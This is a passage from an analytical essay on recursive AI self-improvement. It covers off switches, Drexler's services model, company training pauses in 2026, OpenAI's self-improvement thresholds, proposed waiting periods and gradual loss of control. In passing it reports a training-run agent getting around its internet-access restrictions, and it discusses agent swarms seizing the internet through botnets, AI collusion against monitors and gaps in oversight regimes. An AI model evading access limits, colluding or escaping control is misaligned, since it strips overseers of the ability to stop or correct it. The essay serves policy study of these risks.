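However fast an AI system improves itself, it runs on chips that people own and electricity that people supply. Even a system that produces a successor every week stops if the operator cuts the power. This is a good objection to any account in which intelligence alone is enough to overcome physical barriers, and it suggests practical measures. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads, and they suggest requiring companies to carry out certain tests and deployments on isolated networks.

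An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, though, and all four mechanisms make that harder to know. Using it must also not cause too much harm. If hospitals and banks depend on the same data centre, switching it off does harm immediately, so the operator will want to be very sure first. An operator who can stop a single research project and leave everything else running is much more likely to act.

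The objection depends on people controlling every machine where the system could run. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that might operate outside their developers' infrastructure, in persistent networks that are hard to contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No single person could switch off such a network. His forecast concerned systems more capable than those of September 2026, and most hijacked computers could not run a leading model.

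Securing the weights therefore matters more than the off switch. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, partly to improve the security around that model's weights, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) disputes an earlier step in the argument. He accepts that AI could automate all AI research and that progress might then become extremely fast, but he denies that this would require a system that directs its own growth. He argues that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, and that separate AI services could do each one. Such research might still produce a general agent that transforms itself, but it would not need one.

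Part of his case is that a system that modified itself would give up the advantages of ordinary software engineering. Developers can pool data from many copies of a system, train an upgrade centrally, test it and then release it. An AI system can perform without learning, so each released version can stay fixed. This is easy to overlook because people learn and perform with the same brain.

Drexler also distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in research. People participate when they act inside the development loop, which can slow it down. They guide research when they set objectives and assess results. They monitor it when they watch things like the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so they can intervene. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so Drexler concludes that people could stop participating, let research run at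 full speed, and still keep it safe. For example, a researcher could set a goal in the evening, let the services test a thousand training methods overnight, and assess the results in the morning.

This kind of monitoring works well when the results can be assessed quickly. A four-week safety review is also monitoring, but it delays the loop if the company waits for the verdict. If the loop produces a new version every week, the company has to either slow down or act on reviews that are four versions out of date. Drexler's distinction removes much of the conflict between speed and safety, but the conflict remains when a review takes longer than producing the next version.

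He expects AI systems to help by criticising one another's work, and argues that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. That addresses collusion, but systems with the same blind spots could miss the same faults without colluding.

AI development has also moved away from the services model. The leading companies now give whole research tasks to general agents, perhaps so that they don't have to define every step and connect the pieces. Drexler thought the basic research loop need not have direct effects on the world. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were still inside their developer's own tests.

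Drexler meant his model partly as a recommendation, and he acknowledged that AI services could help someone build dangerous agents and bring serious risks sooner than expected. He is probably right that self-direction is optional. A company could automate most of its research and still have people choose the objectives, the data and the tests, even if this made it slower than a rival that left those choices to AI.

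### A decision that people make

If self-direction is optional, companies can decide not to cross the threshold, and several decisions in 2026 support this view. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. By then, OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

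In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November, it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed far enough.

These pauses show that people could still stop training in 2026, and that companies would sometimes do so even when it put them at a disadvantage. They are weaker evidence about what would happen once a company has fully automated its research, because neither company had done so. Most of the pauses followed an incident or a warning sign, so they are better evidence that companies react to danger than that companies would recognise a threshold in advance.

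Competition limits how long a company can hold back. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing leading models after promising to pace development. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its safety rules in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

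Governments have added to the pressure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Drexler doubts that competition would make leaders hand their most important decisions to AI systems. People let machines guide missiles and make financial trades because speed matters in those tasks. Strategic choices are less urgent and have higher stakes, and a leader can use an AI system's judgement by asking it for options and then choosing one. Even when a response must be fast, people can keep control of strategy by deciding in advance what the response should be, as they do in nuclear planning.

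The learning agenda doesn't divide neatly into strategic and tactical decisions. Deciding whether to build a more capable model is strategic, while choosing which of fifty experiments to run tonight or which examples to keep in the training data looks tactical. But these small choices largely determine the direction of research, so a company can hand control of it to the AI system without anyone deciding to. A manager who approves every experiment this year might approve them in batches next year and read only a summary the year after.

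Outsiders may not notice this, since companies use their best systems internally first. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to report. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Slowing only public releases would leave the self-improvement loop running and make it harder to see.

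So humans make the choice, though no single person necessarily makes it. This objection is strongest where a company has written down in advance what it will not automate and someone outside the company can check.

### Where developers draw the line

Companies have tried to define such lines in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This second rule matters most for self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without being released.

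In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

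These definitions cover capability and speed but not who sets the learning agenda, so a company could hand most of those decisions to its systems before they met either definition. Systems would also meet the speed definition late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, and at that rate a company would produce three more generations while it waited three months for confirmation.

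The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also criticises the framework for not defining which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, or when a model counts as a superhuman research scientist. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's report on the model. The lack of independent evaluation is the most serious of these faults, because an outside body could apply even a vague threshold strictly, whereas a company with a commercial interest in continuing can interpret it generously.

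After the July attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. The company was willing to apply its rule to its own model, but outsiders could not check whether it had done so soon enough.

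Agreeing on a line would also require a common definition of self-improvement, but according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the leading companies still use different ones.

### Reporting, waiting periods and bans

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by gathering information. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. They would also report how they decide to give a system a larger role internally, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong. Outside evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, because tests done only before public release don't cover that earlier use. Evaluators could also work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants and large banks.

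Other proposals would slow the loop itself. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, with tools to verify that companies comply. The measures Ord lists include monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. These measures all have to be ready before an acceleration begins, because lawmakers could not write them quickly enough during one.

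On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the development of the most capable models. The speed limit is a waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable, though it exempts safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

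A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum rules out growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. The wait also gives reviewers time to act on what they find. A four-week review would fit into a 60-day wait but not into Anthropic's 14 days.

The waiting period doesn't limit how much a single generation can gain. Four generations a year, each a hundred times as efficient as the last, would still be extraordinarily fast, which is a reason to combine the wait with the limits on capability suggested by Ord and by Chan and colleagues. But those limits would be hard to enforce because capability has no agreed scale. An inspector could check a waiting period from two dates in a company's records. Anthropic's rule also applies to newly trained models, so an agent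 that rewrote its surrounding program might not trigger it. And research that makes models safer can also make them more capable, so the exemption for safety work could become a loophole.

When people ask what companies would do with the extra time, Amodei answers that the models have changed. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and studying them for signs of danger was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

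Inspection has begun on a small scale. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had similar access to Anthropic's new models as employees have, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting everything the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless auditors can enforce their findings.

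Others object to giving anyone that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and expects that only large companies will be able to afford to follow the rules, which will shut out their competitors. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except the one it favours. These concerns support dividing the power to pause research among several bodies more than they support leaving all of it with the companies.

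Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he objects only because of rivals or also because he is confident in the technology.

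None of these proposals had become American law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but Trump could veto it. Amodei had already argued in September that companies should agree on voluntary standards in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

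### Losing control without a threshold

People could also lose control gradually through ordinary delegation, even if no system ever directed its own learning. Suppose that every year a government hands AI systems a tenth of the decisions that people still make. After ten years, people make about 35% of the decisions, and after twenty years about 12%. Each year looks much like the one before, and the shift happens without a crossover in research, an acceleration or an escape.

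Replacing each official with an AI system could be sensible, because the system makes better decisions. But if people later wanted to reverse these changes, the officials who knew how to do the work would have retired, and switching the systems off would also stop pensions, hospital appointments and the electricity supply. People would still have the legal right to stop the systems but could no longer use it. This would meet the definition of losing control as well as an intelligence explosion would.

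Chan and colleagues describe a political version of this danger. Governments need the cooperation of many people to exercise power, and those people can refuse. If AI takes over key state functions, a small group needs fewer people to agree before it can seize or keep power. The AI systems might do exactly what that group ordered, so the group would still control them even though everyone else had lost control.

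Drexler advises letting AI systems propose options and having people choose among them. This offers some protection, but how much depends on the quality of the options. He warns that when developers compete for users, the most successful systems may be those that give the most appealing advice, even if it is harmful. A minister who always chooses from three attractive plans proposed by an AI system has less control over the decision than it seems.

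A gradual loss of control would at least leave people more time. They could notice it over years, return decisions to people one area at a time, and keep staff who know how to do the work. But the measures against runaway self-improvement would not help much. For example, a 90-day wait between generations of models would not stop a government from giving more of its work to the same model.
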